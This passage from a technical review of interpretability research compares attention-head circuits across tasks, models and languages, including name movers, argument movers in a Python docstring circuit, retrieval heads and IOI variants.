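The model's answer depends on which layer is overwritten. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, overwriting the stream before layer 13 leaves the answer as "architect". Overwriting it after layer 27 makes the model answer "Valencia", because by then the stored stream contains the answer to prompt A. At layers 15 and 16, the model answers "Cusco", which is the answer to A's question about B's story. It answers such questions as accurately as it answers normal prompts.

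The middle layers at the last position therefore contain a request that the model can apply to a different story, and the later layers look up the answer. Variengien and Winsor tested this on the 106 model-task pairs where the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of them, request-patching at the best layer preserved at least 70% of the normal probability of the correct answer. It worked even when one prompt put its question before the story and the other put it after, so the request does not depend on the prompt's layout. The main exception was a simple pattern-matching task in large models, where they suspect that the layers that form the request overlap with those that retrieve the answer.

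The color circuit of GPT-2 Medium fits this division, with content gatherers in layers 11 to 13 and the main movers from layer 15 onward. Request-patching extends this two-step description to many more tasks and much larger models.

However, request-patching cannot show that the same heads do the retrieving. It replaces the sum of everything earlier layers have written at the last position, and every later head and MLP can still respond to the change. A model in which one late head fetches only cities and another fetches only jobs would answer "Cusco" after request-patching, and so would a model in which a single head fetches both.

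Variengien and Winsor examined individual components in one case, Pythia-2.8b answering questions about stories. Using path patching, they listed the components that accounted for more than 3% of the total direct effect on each prompt. On average, the lists for two prompts shared only 18% of their components. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83%, so noise in the method explains little of the variation. The overlap was higher among prompts that asked the same question, but still partial, at 23% for questions about the city and 56% for questions about the time of day.

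The fixed cutoff probably exaggerates the differences, because a head that contributes 3.1% on one prompt and 2.9% on the next counts as present on the first and absent on the second. But the cutoff can't explain why some heads contribute substantially only when the answer is one particular city. Head 22.9 attends to the city and promotes it when the city is Cusco, and head 20.3 does the same for Valencia. These heads work like movers but are far more specialized than the name movers of GPT-2 Small.

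Attention heads also perform only part of the retrieval step. In Pythia-2.8b, late MLPs made the largest direct contributions. To test how far attention alone could determine the answer, Variengien and Winsor forced every head to attend to the story as it would for a different question. The model then gave that question's answer a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.69 after request-patching. So although models of very different sizes share the two-step procedure, the components that carry out the second step can change with the content of a single prompt.

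### Heads that many relations share

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied contextual entrainment, a kind of unwanted copying in which a word becomes more likely merely because it appeared earlier. In "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence is true but irrelevant, and it makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Earlier work had concluded that the heads behind this effect are largely specific to one task or relation. To find out how specialized these heads are, Zheng and Shi searched for them separately on many relations.

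Zheng and Shi used 19 relations in four families, including association (a country and its capital) and part–whole (a wheel and a car). For each relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads for the 80 whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They also ran the search on a mixture of all the relations.

They measured success by recovery, the share of the lost preference that ablation restores. If "Beijing" leads "Tokyo" by 5 logits without the first sentence and by 1 with it, an ablation that brings the lead back to 3 has a recovery of 0.5. A recovery above 1 means the ablation made the lead larger than it was without the first sentence.

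| Heads removed (80 in each case) | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the tested relation itself | 1.40 |
| Found on relations of the same family | 1.31 |
| Found on the same family, excluding the heads from the full mixture | 0.96 |
| Rarely found in searches on single relations | 0.08 |

On average, 33 of the 80 heads found by searching on a single relation were also found by searching on the full mixture, compared with about six expected by chance. Of the 80 heads from the mixture, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation search. However, heads found on one relation worked best on that relation, somewhat less well on others in its family, and least well on other families. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mixture of shared and more specialized heads. They replicated the main experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

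This pattern lies between the general movers of GPT-2 Medium and the single-city heads of Pythia-2.8b. It may also explain why two searches can return different lists even when a model reuses heads, since each search finds specialized heads as well as the common ones.

Removing a head, though, shows only that it contributes to the unwanted copying. Some of the 80 heads may attend to "Tokyo" and promote it, as a mover would. Others may detect the repeated phrase "The capital of" or influence the heads that do the copying. The shared core is therefore not necessarily a set of movers.

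### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Researchers who study how models handle long documents call heads that copy "retrieval heads". To find these heads, they hide a sentence (the "needle") in a long text and ask a question that only this sentence answers. While the model reproduces the needle, they check for each head whether the input token it attends to most is the token the model outputs. A head that passes this check on four tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.4.

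In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) count a head as a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.01. Llama-3.1-8B has 183 such heads across five languages, and 84 of them (46%) meet the threshold in all five. Disabling the 25 highest-scoring heads lowered the model's accuracy on reasoning tests by an average of 19.5 percentage points, so the model uses them for more than finding hidden sentences.

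A retrieval head resembles a mover head because it attends to a token as the model outputs it. But the score doesn't measure what the head writes, so a head could score well while another component raises the token's logit. The threshold is also lenient, admitting 18% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, so a name mover could easily be on the list by chance.

Which heads rank highest also depends on the test. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compares several ways of finding retrieval heads to rank documents by relevance. The paper's own top eight heads and the top eight from the hidden-sentence test had no heads in common in Llama-3.1-8B and two in common in Mistral-7B. The use of the name "retrieval heads" in two studies is therefore weak evidence that they found the same component.

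Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, also use "retrieval heads" in another sense, for heads whose output points to the right answer in factual recall, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of Japan. These heads resemble the ones that name capitals in GPT-2 Medium more than they resemble the ones that copy a hidden sentence.

Yang and colleagues also found heads whose output describes the task itself. One of them, head 16.25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is another shared head whose output depends on the task. It writes in the direction of "cities" on prompts about capitals and in the direction of "companies" on prompts about manufacturers. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether a prompt described the task in words or gave examples, but unrelated tasks often used different heads.

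It appears to be an open question whether any of these heads are also name movers on IOI. Zheng and Shi selected their heads using relations between words, and Patel and colleagues selected theirs using hidden sentences. Neither group used IOI prompts or compared its heads with an IOI circuit. Both studies include a version of Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers should be able to check by tracing the heads that copy names on IOI in that model and comparing them with the heads each study selected.

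Li and Subramani made the closest existing comparison, using six tasks that included IOI and color copying. In Llama-3.2-3B, the components common to all six circuits were mostly MLPs, and the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles. This result fits the idea of general heads, but it does not show that these heads are name movers.

Two tasks may also share a head more because their answers have the same format than because the model solves them the same way. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that components chosen on symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language. However, both sets of prompts called for a yes or no answer, so the shared components might help the model weigh evidence or might only help it produce those two words. The paper's review of earlier work concludes that circuits can be reused, but that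 researchers should not assume in advance that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

| Task | Model | Heads shared with IOI | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored objects | GPT-2 Medium | 25 heads, including movers 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | Path patching, plus attention and output on both tasks |
| World capitals | GPT-2 Medium | Movers 16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12; weaker effects from 15.14 and 17.4 | Path patching and attention |
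| Greater-than | GPT-2 Medium | Induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9; arguably mover 14.14 | Path patching |
| Three-letter acronyms | GPT-2 Small | Name mover 9.9, backup 10.10, and heads 2.2, 4.11 and 5.8 | Activation patching, attention and weights; matched by head number |
| 15 retrieval tasks | 18 models, up to 70 billion parameters | Not tested | Patching of whole layers at the last position |
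| Questions about stories | Pythia-2.8b | Not tested; the main components vary from prompt to prompt | Path patching and attention |
| 19 word relations | Llama-3.1-8B | Apparently not tested; the relations share a core of heads with one another | Ablation of heads found by an automated search |
| Hidden sentences in long texts | Llama-3.1-8B and two other models | Apparently not tested; 42–58% of retrieval heads work in all five languages | Match between attention and output, plus disabling heads |

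## Are the heads that complete Python docstrings the same kind of component?

They do a similar job to name mover heads, though researchers have tested only part of the similarity. In a small model trained partly on Python code, two heads in the last layer attend to the name of a function's argument and raise its score as the next word. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, called them argument mover heads and wrote that they "resemble" name movers. These heads are in a different model from GPT-2, so the comparison concerns a shared role rather than reuse of the same head.

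The model, attn-only-4l, has four layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda released it in a set of toy models meant for this kind of study. Heimersheim and Janiak looked for a task that this model did much better than a similar three-layer model, and completing docstrings was the clearest example. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses the docstring circuit, wrongly places that circuit in GPT-2 Small.

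### The docstring task

A docstring is a piece of text at the start of a Python function that describes the function. One convention gives each argument, or input, a line that begins with ":param", in the same order as in the definition:

```python
def f(self, load, size, files, last):
    """short description

    :param load: first note
    :param size: second note
    :param
```

The next word should be "files". Heimersheim and Janiak picked argument names and descriptions at random, so the model couldn't rely on the words' meanings, but it still predicted the right argument about 75% of the time.

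A model could get this answer in at least three ways. It could look up the last argument described, "size", in the definition and predict the next one. It could count lines and predict the third argument on the third line. Or it could rule out the arguments that have already appeared twice and pick the earliest of the rest. GPT-2 Small rules out repeated names in a similar way on indirect object identification (IOI).

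To study the first method alone, Heimersheim and Janiak left the docstring unchanged but added arguments to the definition, making it, for example, "road, song, load, size, files, last". Looking up "size" still gives the correct answer, "files", but counting lines now gives "load" and ruling out repeated words gives "road". Accuracy fell to 56%, well above the 17% expected from a random choice among six arguments. The researchers were fairly certain that the model also counts lines to some degree, so part of the drop may come from line counting, which now gives a wrong argument. They did not investigate why the model would learn both methods.

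Their logit difference is the score of the right argument minus the highest score of any other argument name. It averaged only 0.5 on the altered prompts. A difference of 0.5 makes the right argument about 1.6 times as probable as the next most probable argument name. As with the colored objects, the measure covers the choice among argument names but not why the model predicts an argument name at all.

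### From "size" to "files"

Heimersheim and Janiak traced the circuit by activation patching. They altered the prompts in three ways, each removing a different piece of information, so they could follow each piece separately.

| Words replaced at random | Information removed | Main heads this revealed |
|---|---|---|
| "files" in the definition | The answer itself | 3.0 and 3.6 |
| "load" and "size" in the definition | Which argument comes before "files" | 1.4 and 2.0 |
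| "load" and "size" in the docstring | Which argument the docstring described last | 1.4 |

In the definition, the model has to record at "files" that "size" came just before it. Head 1.4 first attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and copies information about it to the comma. In the next layer, head 2.0 attends from "files" to that comma and copies the information to "files". Both heads attend to the last few tokens, not strictly to the previous one, so Heimersheim and Janiak called them fuzzy previous token heads. Replacing "load" had little effect, so the model relies mostly on the one preceding argument.

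In the docstring, the model has to bring "size" to the final "param", where it makes its prediction. Head 1.4 does this too, but here it works as an induction head, finding the earlier "param" and attending to the word after it. This requires an earlier head to have recorded at "size" that the preceding token was "param". Heimersheim and Janiak attribute this step to head 0.2, with less confidence than the other steps. Their main experiments could not detect it because all the prompts had the same "param" tokens in the same places, but a separate test that replaced the second "param" pointed to head 0.2.

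Both "load" and "size" follow a "param", so simple induction would treat them alike, yet head 1.4 attends much more to "size". Head 0.4 causes this difference. It gives every earlier token about the same attention score, so the share of its attention that goes to the first token shrinks at later positions. That share indicates position, as it does in GPT-2 Small's acronym circuit. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at "load" and "size", head 1.4's preference reversed. Swapping the two words' position embeddings barely changed the preference.

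The two routes meet in the last layer. The final "param" now holds information about "size", and so does "files" in the definition. Argument movers 3.0 and 3.6 use this match to attend from "param" to "files" and carry "files" to "param", where the model predicts the next word. Both heads attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to the right one as to each of the others. With six arguments, the right one gets about 29% of the attention that goes to arguments, compared with 17% if the heads had no preference. This weak preference fits the small logit difference.

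Two other heads have supporting roles. Nearly all of head 0.5's effect comes from transforming the current token's vector into a form that later heads use, although it looks like a duplicate token head. Head 1.2 makes the argument movers attend less to "size" in the docstring, which makes the model less likely to repeat it.

### How much of the behavior the circuit explains

To test whether these eight heads are enough, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the outputs of all the other heads with outputs from altered prompts.

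| Heads left intact | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The eight heads described above | 42% |
| The eight plus 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All heads | 56% |
| All heads except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads recover 64% of the full model's lead over chance (25 of 39 percentage points). Eleven heads slightly outperform the full model, but this doesn't show that the explanation is complete, because part of the full model works against the right answer. Without heads 0.0 and 2.2, the model reaches 72%, and the eight heads recover only 45% of that larger lead over chance. Heimersheim and Janiak suspected that 2.2 is a negative head like those in the IOI circuit, but left the question open. They also could not say what the three added heads do. Head 2.3, for example, attends to all the arguments in the definition without distinguishing the right one, and it seems to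 matter only when most other heads are disabled.

A circuit can also match the full model's accuracy while failing on different prompts. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports a test on only the prompts that the full model gets right. When the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages, the eight heads were right on 54% of these prompts and the eleven on 66%. The eleven-head circuit therefore fails on about a third of the prompts it is supposed to explain, and some of its successes in the original test were probably on prompts that the full model gets wrong.

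The original test checked a list of heads but not the connections between them. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, reconstructed the 37 connections that Heimersheim and Janiak had described and cut all the others. The average logit difference fell from 0.48 to −1.6, which means that the strongest wrong argument outscored the right one on average. When they kept all 464 connections involving the eight heads, it was −0.62. An automated search, which removed connections one by one as long as this barely reduced the logit difference, found a set of 98 connections that reached 0.32. The original description of the circuit evidently left out connections that matter.

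The circuit was also missing token positions. The original description has each head working at particular tokens, such as head 2.0 at "files", but the original test let every head work at every token. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) restricted the heads to the tokens named in the description, the scores dropped considerably, which suggests that other tokens also matter significantly. The scores also depended on whether the connections outside the circuit carried averages or values from another prompt. Results vary between prompts too. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found cases in which the circuit's mismatch with the model was more than five standard deviations from its average.

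Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran three strict tests on the circuit. It passed the test for unnecessary connections but failed the tests of whether it performs as well as the full model and whether removing it leaves nothing relevant to the task. Removing the circuit did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model, but not clearly more than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the whole model. The model is so small that a random circuit may well include important connections, so this last result is weaker evidence against the circuit than it may seem.

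The evidence for the argument movers is stronger than the evidence for the steps before them. Conmy and colleagues' search recovered both argument movers, heads 3.0 and 3.6, along with heads 0.5, 1.4 and 2.0. The method in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* also kept both argument movers and head 1.4, but left out head 2.0, which is essential to the route through the definition. Researchers still use the circuit to test such tools, most recently in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), which measures numerical errors in the scores that rank connections.

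### Argument movers and name movers compared

| | Name movers in GPT-2 Small | Argument movers in attn-only-4l |
|---|---|---|
| Attend from | The final "to" | The final "param" |
| Attend to | Mostly the right name, with 0.59 of their attention on average | All argument names, with about twice as much on the right one |
| Get their directions from | Inhibition heads, which indicate the name to avoid | Heads 1.4 and 2.0, which indicate the argument that comes just before the answer |
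| Effect on the answer | Raise the right name's score | Raise the right argument's score |
| Copy score | Above 95% | Apparently none published |

The heads differ most in how they find their target. On IOI, the signal directs attention away from a token and mostly encodes a position, while on docstrings it directs attention toward a token and mostly encodes a word's identity. Heimersheim and Janiak changed the words in the prompt but not their positions, so a signal made only of fixed positions would have been the same in both runs, and patching it would have had no effect. Head 1.2, which steers attention away from the docstring's own copy of "size", is the closest to an inhibition head here, but its effect is small.

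The docstring circuit's signal also reaches both the queries and the keys, whereas the inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries. Head 1.4 puts "size" into the movers' queries at "param", and head 2.0 puts "size" into the key at "files". *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes between surrounding words that contain information from which the answer can be recovered and those that influence how much the final position attends to the entity itself. In the key at "files", "size" has the second role, since it contains no information about the next argument's name.

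This way of finding the target makes the argument movers look much like induction heads. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to the argument that followed an earlier occurrence of "size". Unlike in ordinary induction, "size" is not the current word, so head 1.4 has to fetch it first. Heimersheim and Janiak called the method "docstring induction". The labels "induction" and "mover" are compatible, because the first describes how a head chooses its target and the second describes what it does with the target. Most of GPT-2 Small's name movers also promote the correct next token on repeated random sequences, the standard test for induction.

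The evidence on what the argument movers write is indirect but fairly good. Activation patching isolates a direct effect here because heads 3.0 and 3.6 are in the last layer of a model without MLPs, so no later head or MLP processes their output. When Heimersheim and Janiak replaced "files" in the definition and patched these heads' outputs into a normal run, the right argument lost much of its lead. The heads must therefore write something that depends on "files" and directly favors it over the other arguments.

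Copying would produce this result, but a copy score computed on argument names would test more broadly whether the heads copy. Neither Heimersheim and Janiak's post nor Conmy and colleagues' paper reports such a test, and later evaluations of the circuit seem to have focused on which heads and connections belong in it. The test would take little compute, but it would probably have to start from the residual stream after layer 0, because head 0.5 transforms the words before they reach the mover heads. Wang and colleagues similarly computed copy scores after GPT-2 Small's first MLP.

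*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example of fuller evidence, also on Python code. In a model trained to have few connections, one head helps close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One internal signal responds to both kinds of mark and serves as the head's key, which determines where the head attends. Another signal is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and serves as the value, which determines what the head writes. The paper explains these two steps separately, whereas for the argument movers, where they attend is much better documented than what they write.

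A further test would be to run IOI prompts on attn-only-4l, if the model can do that task at all, and see whether heads 3.0 and 3.6 also copy people's names. This would show whether the model uses the same heads for both tasks, as GPT-2 Medium does for names and colors. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Heimersheim and Janiak had some early success finding similar docstring circuits in three- and four-layer models with MLPs.

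### The several jobs of head 1.4

Head 1.4 acts as a fuzzy previous token head at the comma and as an induction head at the final "param" within a single prompt. Conmy and colleagues' search could not separate these two roles because it treated each head as one unit across all positions.

Heimersheim and Janiak tested what determines the head's behavior with short prompts in which three random words stood between two copies of the same token. With "param" as the repeated token, head 1.4 attended from the second copy to the word after the first, as an induction head would. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which the researchers interpret as inactivity. The preceding token also matters, since the head switched to induction when an equals sign came just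 before the second comma. That would be useful in definitions with default values, such as "size=None, files=", where the token before the comma is not the argument's name.

Janiak and coauthors followed this up in November 2023 with text from the model's training data. They sorted about five million attention patterns, one for each position in 5,000 passages, into simple types of behavior. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common, followed by inactivity and by patterns that fitted none of the types. At some line breaks with indentation, about 87% of the patterns remained unclassified. In many of these, the head apparently attended from one line break to another with deeper indentation.

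They then built prompts around three of these behaviors and forced the head to attend only to the start of the text at the position where each behavior mattered.

| Behavior of head 1.4 | Right answers, head intact | Right answers, attention overridden | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
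| Attending to previous tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Overriding the head's attention at other positions made little difference, so each behavior contributes to the prediction at a particular position. The prompts were simple templates, 120 for induction and 50 for each of the others, so the results show that all three behaviors can matter but not how often the model depends on the head in ordinary code. Janiak and coauthors suggest that using one head for several jobs saves parameters, but they did not work out how its weights produce the different patterns. Apparently no one has surveyed heads 3.0 and 3.6 in a similar way, so "argument mover" describes what they do on docstrings and may be only part of what they do elsewhere.

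## Do the heads do the same work when the sentence is reworded or translated?

The heads generally do the same work, but other parts of the model may direct them differently. In GPT-2 Small, name mover 9.9 copies the right name whichever person the sentence mentions first, although the signals that guide its attention depend on the order. In multilingual models, mostly the same heads are active on translated indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, but some of the signals between the heads depend on the language.

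### Repeating the right name

According to the published explanation, the IOI circuit outputs the name that does not repeat, so it should fail when a rewording repeats both names. In November 2024, researchers tested GPT-2 Small on two such variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the indirect object's name appears two or three times before the model has to predict it.

A DoubleIO prompt could read "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired, and John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary". Duplicate token heads at the second "Mary" can attend to the first, just as they do for "John". The inhibition heads at "to" then have two repeated names to act on. If they steered the name movers away from both equally, the movers might give each name 0.3 of their attention. This would raise both logits by the same amount, so the logit difference would be zero.

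With the rest of the model ablated, the circuit still solved both variants and outperformed the full model. The researchers called the cause "S2 hacking", after S2, the usual label for the subject's second mention. The original circuit includes its duplicate token and induction heads only at that position. When researchers isolate the circuit, they replace what these heads write elsewhere with averages, which erases the evidence that "Mary" also occurs twice. Only the repetition of "John" remains, so the inhibition heads steer the name movers toward "Mary" as usual. The isolation method therefore gives the circuit its advantage by building in the position of the name to avoid.

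The full model also solves the variants, even though it can detect both repetitions. Its circuits for the variants contain every component of the original circuit, including the three name movers, plus 10 more connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. All the added connections feed into heads that were already in the circuit. The DoubleIO circuit shares 92% of its connections with the original and the TripleIO circuit shares 85%, which is consistent with an original circuit of about 115 connections, all of them kept in both variants. This is good evidence that the heads are reused, but the counts do not show how the added input keeps the repetition of "Mary" from canceling that of "John".

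S2 hacking is a reason not to judge the model by its isolated circuit. The isolated circuit can also behave very differently from the full model on ordinary IOI prompts that haven't been reworded, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* found.

### Larger changes to the task

DoubleIO and TripleIO leave most of the sentence intact. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes, such as adding a third person or replacing the names with single letters. They built a separate circuit for each of seven IOI variants, keeping the 5% of the model's connections with the largest estimated effects, then tested each circuit on related variants.

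Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit preserves. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the model with every connection ablated has −1, a circuit that reaches 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

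| Model | Circuits work in both directions | In one direction only | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0 pairs | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Most circuits therefore transfer one way but not the other. This may be because one variant needs everything the other does and more, or because the two mechanisms only partly overlap. These results are less favorable to reuse than those for DoubleIO, but they concern connections, so a transferred circuit could contain the right name movers and still fail because it lacks a few connections that control them.

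Different connections do not always mean a different computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the words in a copying task were. Their search returned different circuits for rare and common words in five Pythia models, but connections found on one group of words also helped on the others. Researchers have to look at what the connections carry to establish that a rewording changes the mechanism.

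### Tracing one prompt at a time

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt, using a single run of the model and no patching. Most circuit studies average over many prompts, which can merge several circuits into one.

Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends where it does. Before the attention shares are scaled to add up to 1, the score that position i gives to position j is

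score(i, j) = Σₖ (x(i) · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x(j))

where x(i) and x(j) are the residual streams at the two positions. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from a singular value decomposition, which splits the head's query-key matrix into simple parts. In GPT-2 Small, each head has up to 64 of them. Each part compares one direction at the attending position with one at the attended position, and a match raises the score. The tracing then works backward from the answer:

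1. Pick a head that directly affects the answer, such as 9.9 at the final "to", and a token it attends to strongly.
2. Split the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote there, and split each of these outputs along the directions uₖ (or vₖ for the attended position). Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention to that token, taking into account that all tokens compete for attention.
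4. Remove the candidates, largest contribution first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
5. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

For IOI, the threshold was 2.5 times an equal share of attention. With 15 tokens, an equal share is about 0.07, so the threshold is about 0.17. If head 9.9 puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", the method removes signals until that share drops below 0.17.

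Franco and colleagues used 3,000 English prompts, made from 15 wordings and two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject. The indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts, such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and second in BABA prompts, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

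They traced the prompts the model answered correctly and treated each trace as a set of items, where each item is a connection and the direction it uses. The distance between two traces is 1 minus their Jaccard similarity. For example, if two traces contain 200 different items between them and share 80, the distance is 1 − 80/200 = 0.6. They then clustered the traces by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

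In GPT-2 Small, the traces split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear grouping by wording inside either. In Pythia-160m, they formed many small clusters that matched the wording and showed little sign of the name order. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, they didn't group sharply by name order or wording. The clusters generally became clearer when the researchers compared connections instead of components, and clearer again when they added the directions, so a list of active heads misses some of what changes with the prompt.

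One extra word in a prompt can change the circuit that Pythia-160m uses. A prompt about people "commuting to" a station contains "to" twice, whereas one about people "working at" a store contains it only at the end. The circuits for the two prompts are very similar, but on the first prompt the model uses head 4.5 an additional time, at the final "to". Franco and colleagues suggest that this marks the second "to" as the one that introduces the recipient.

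### What changes around head 9.9

Franco and colleagues compared the two clusters in GPT-2 Small using the most typical trace from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. They added up the signals that each head received and compared the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Some heads, including induction head 5.9, received nearly the same signals in both traces. But for name mover 9.9, the similarity between the signals was negative at the final "to", where the head forms its query, and near zero at the tokens it attends to. The head still attended to the right name and contributed to the right answer in both traces.

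On the BABA prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which makes head 9.9 attend more to "Kelly" and less to "Jack". On the ABBA prompt, the correct name, "Justin", is the first item, so this signal cannot identify it, and head 9.9 instead depends on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

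The two circuits share one cue. On both prompts, MLPs 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 mark the right name as a proper noun, and a matching signal at "to" makes name movers 9.9 and 10.0 attend to that name more. This cue can help a name mover find a name, but not choose between two names.

These descriptions are less certain than the traces. A language model wrote them after reading passages in which each signal was strong, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive. The detailed comparison is also limited to one typical prompt per cluster. ACC++ can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused the MLP to write that signal.

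The negative similarity also doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism is different. *Talking Heads* found that the inhibition signal to head 9.9 depends on the order of the names. If "avoid the first name" and "avoid the second name" are opposite values of one signal, swapping the names would reverse the signal without changing the mechanism. But a reversal alone should leave the set of connections and directions about the same, so it would not explain why the traces form two clean clusters, and the circuits for the two orders probably differ in more than the sign of one signal.

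The order of the names also affects attention in both layers of a much smaller model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* describes this model, which has one head per layer and was trained only on IOI. In the first layer, the repeated name attends more to the other name in one order and more to its own earlier mention in the other order. The first head thus gathers information at the repeated name for the second head to use.

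A model can therefore reuse a head without reusing all the connections that control it. Head 9.9 has the same weights on every prompt, but different components can supply the signals that determine which name it attends to. On DoubleIO, GPT-2 Small uses the same heads and connections, plus some new connections. When the name order changes, it uses the same name mover, but what controls that head partly changes.

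Conversely, different heads can receive closely matching signals at the attending position, as head 3.2 does in the typical BABA trace and head 4.7 does in the typical ABBA trace. Comparing head numbers would count this as a difference between the circuits, although the model seems to be sending similar information by another route.

### English and Chinese

A translated prompt has the same structure but almost none of the same words. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies IOI in English and Chinese. It tests whether the multilingual model BLOOM-560M uses the same heads in both languages, and compares GPT-2 Small, trained on English, with a distilled version of the Chinese model CPM that has the same architecture. Because the last two are separate models, their heads can be matched only by role.

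| Model | Language | Prefers the right name to the other | Ranks the right name first of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | English | 100% | 96% |
| BLOOM-560M | Chinese | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-2 Small | English | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| CPM (distilled) | Chinese | 84.5% | 57.5% |

For BLOOM, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each head contributed substantially to the residual stream on 50 prompts in each language. The frequencies for English and Chinese IOI correlated at 0.72. The correlation between English IOI and an English past-tense task, used as a control, was 0.48. Head use was therefore more similar between the two languages on IOI than between the two tasks in English. But the control correlation is far from zero, so part of the overlap between languages probably comes from heads that are active on many tasks.

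A head's activity does not show whether it copies. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used path patching, which identified largely the same heads at each step in both languages. They checked the heads' roles with the measures from the original IOI study. By these tests, BLOOM uses most of the same IOI circuit in both languages, from the heads that detect repetition to the name movers that copy the answer.

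The Chinese-only model, CPM, has its own name movers. Heads 8.9 and 9.10 copy the indirect object, while head 11.7 copies both names. When Zhang and colleagues ablated inhibition head 7.0, the name movers promoted both names instead of favoring the right one. This is good evidence that CPM learned the link between inhibition and copying as well as the copying itself, even though it was trained on a different language from GPT-2 Small.

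GPT-2 Small's negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, whereas copy suppression head 11.2 in CPM lowers the score of the repeated name, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 Medium. This difference need not come from the language, since GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, two English models of different sizes, differ in a similar way. Head 11.2 gets its information directly from the duplicate token heads, not through the inhibition heads.

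Zhang and colleagues' past tense task requires different answers in English and Chinese. The prompts say that someone does something now and also did it yesterday, and the model has to supply the second verb. English changes the verb ("walk" to "walked"), but Chinese does not. The researchers used Qwen2-0.5B because BLOOM did poorly on the task in Chinese.

Three copying heads, 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13, mattered in both languages. Without them, English past-tense verbs fell 142 places on average in the model's ranking of possible next words, and Chinese verbs fell 202. These heads also promote other forms of the verb and words with related meanings, so they copy less exactly than the name movers of GPT-2 Small. Two other heads, 19.4 and 19.5, promote the past tense and are important mainly in English. With the last few MLPs removed, the right verb ranked first on 18% of English prompts, down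 from 58%, but the Chinese results barely changed. Qwen seems to use the same copying heads for both languages and extra components for the English verb ending.

Related evidence comes from subject–verb agreement, as in "she walks" and "they walk". *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports that heads with a large effect in two languages tend to attend to similar parts of the prompt in both. In languages whose verbs do not change with the subject, the heads that promote the right verb attend less to the pronoun. This comparison covers attention, so two languages could look alike even if different signals produced the attention.

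### Four languages in one model

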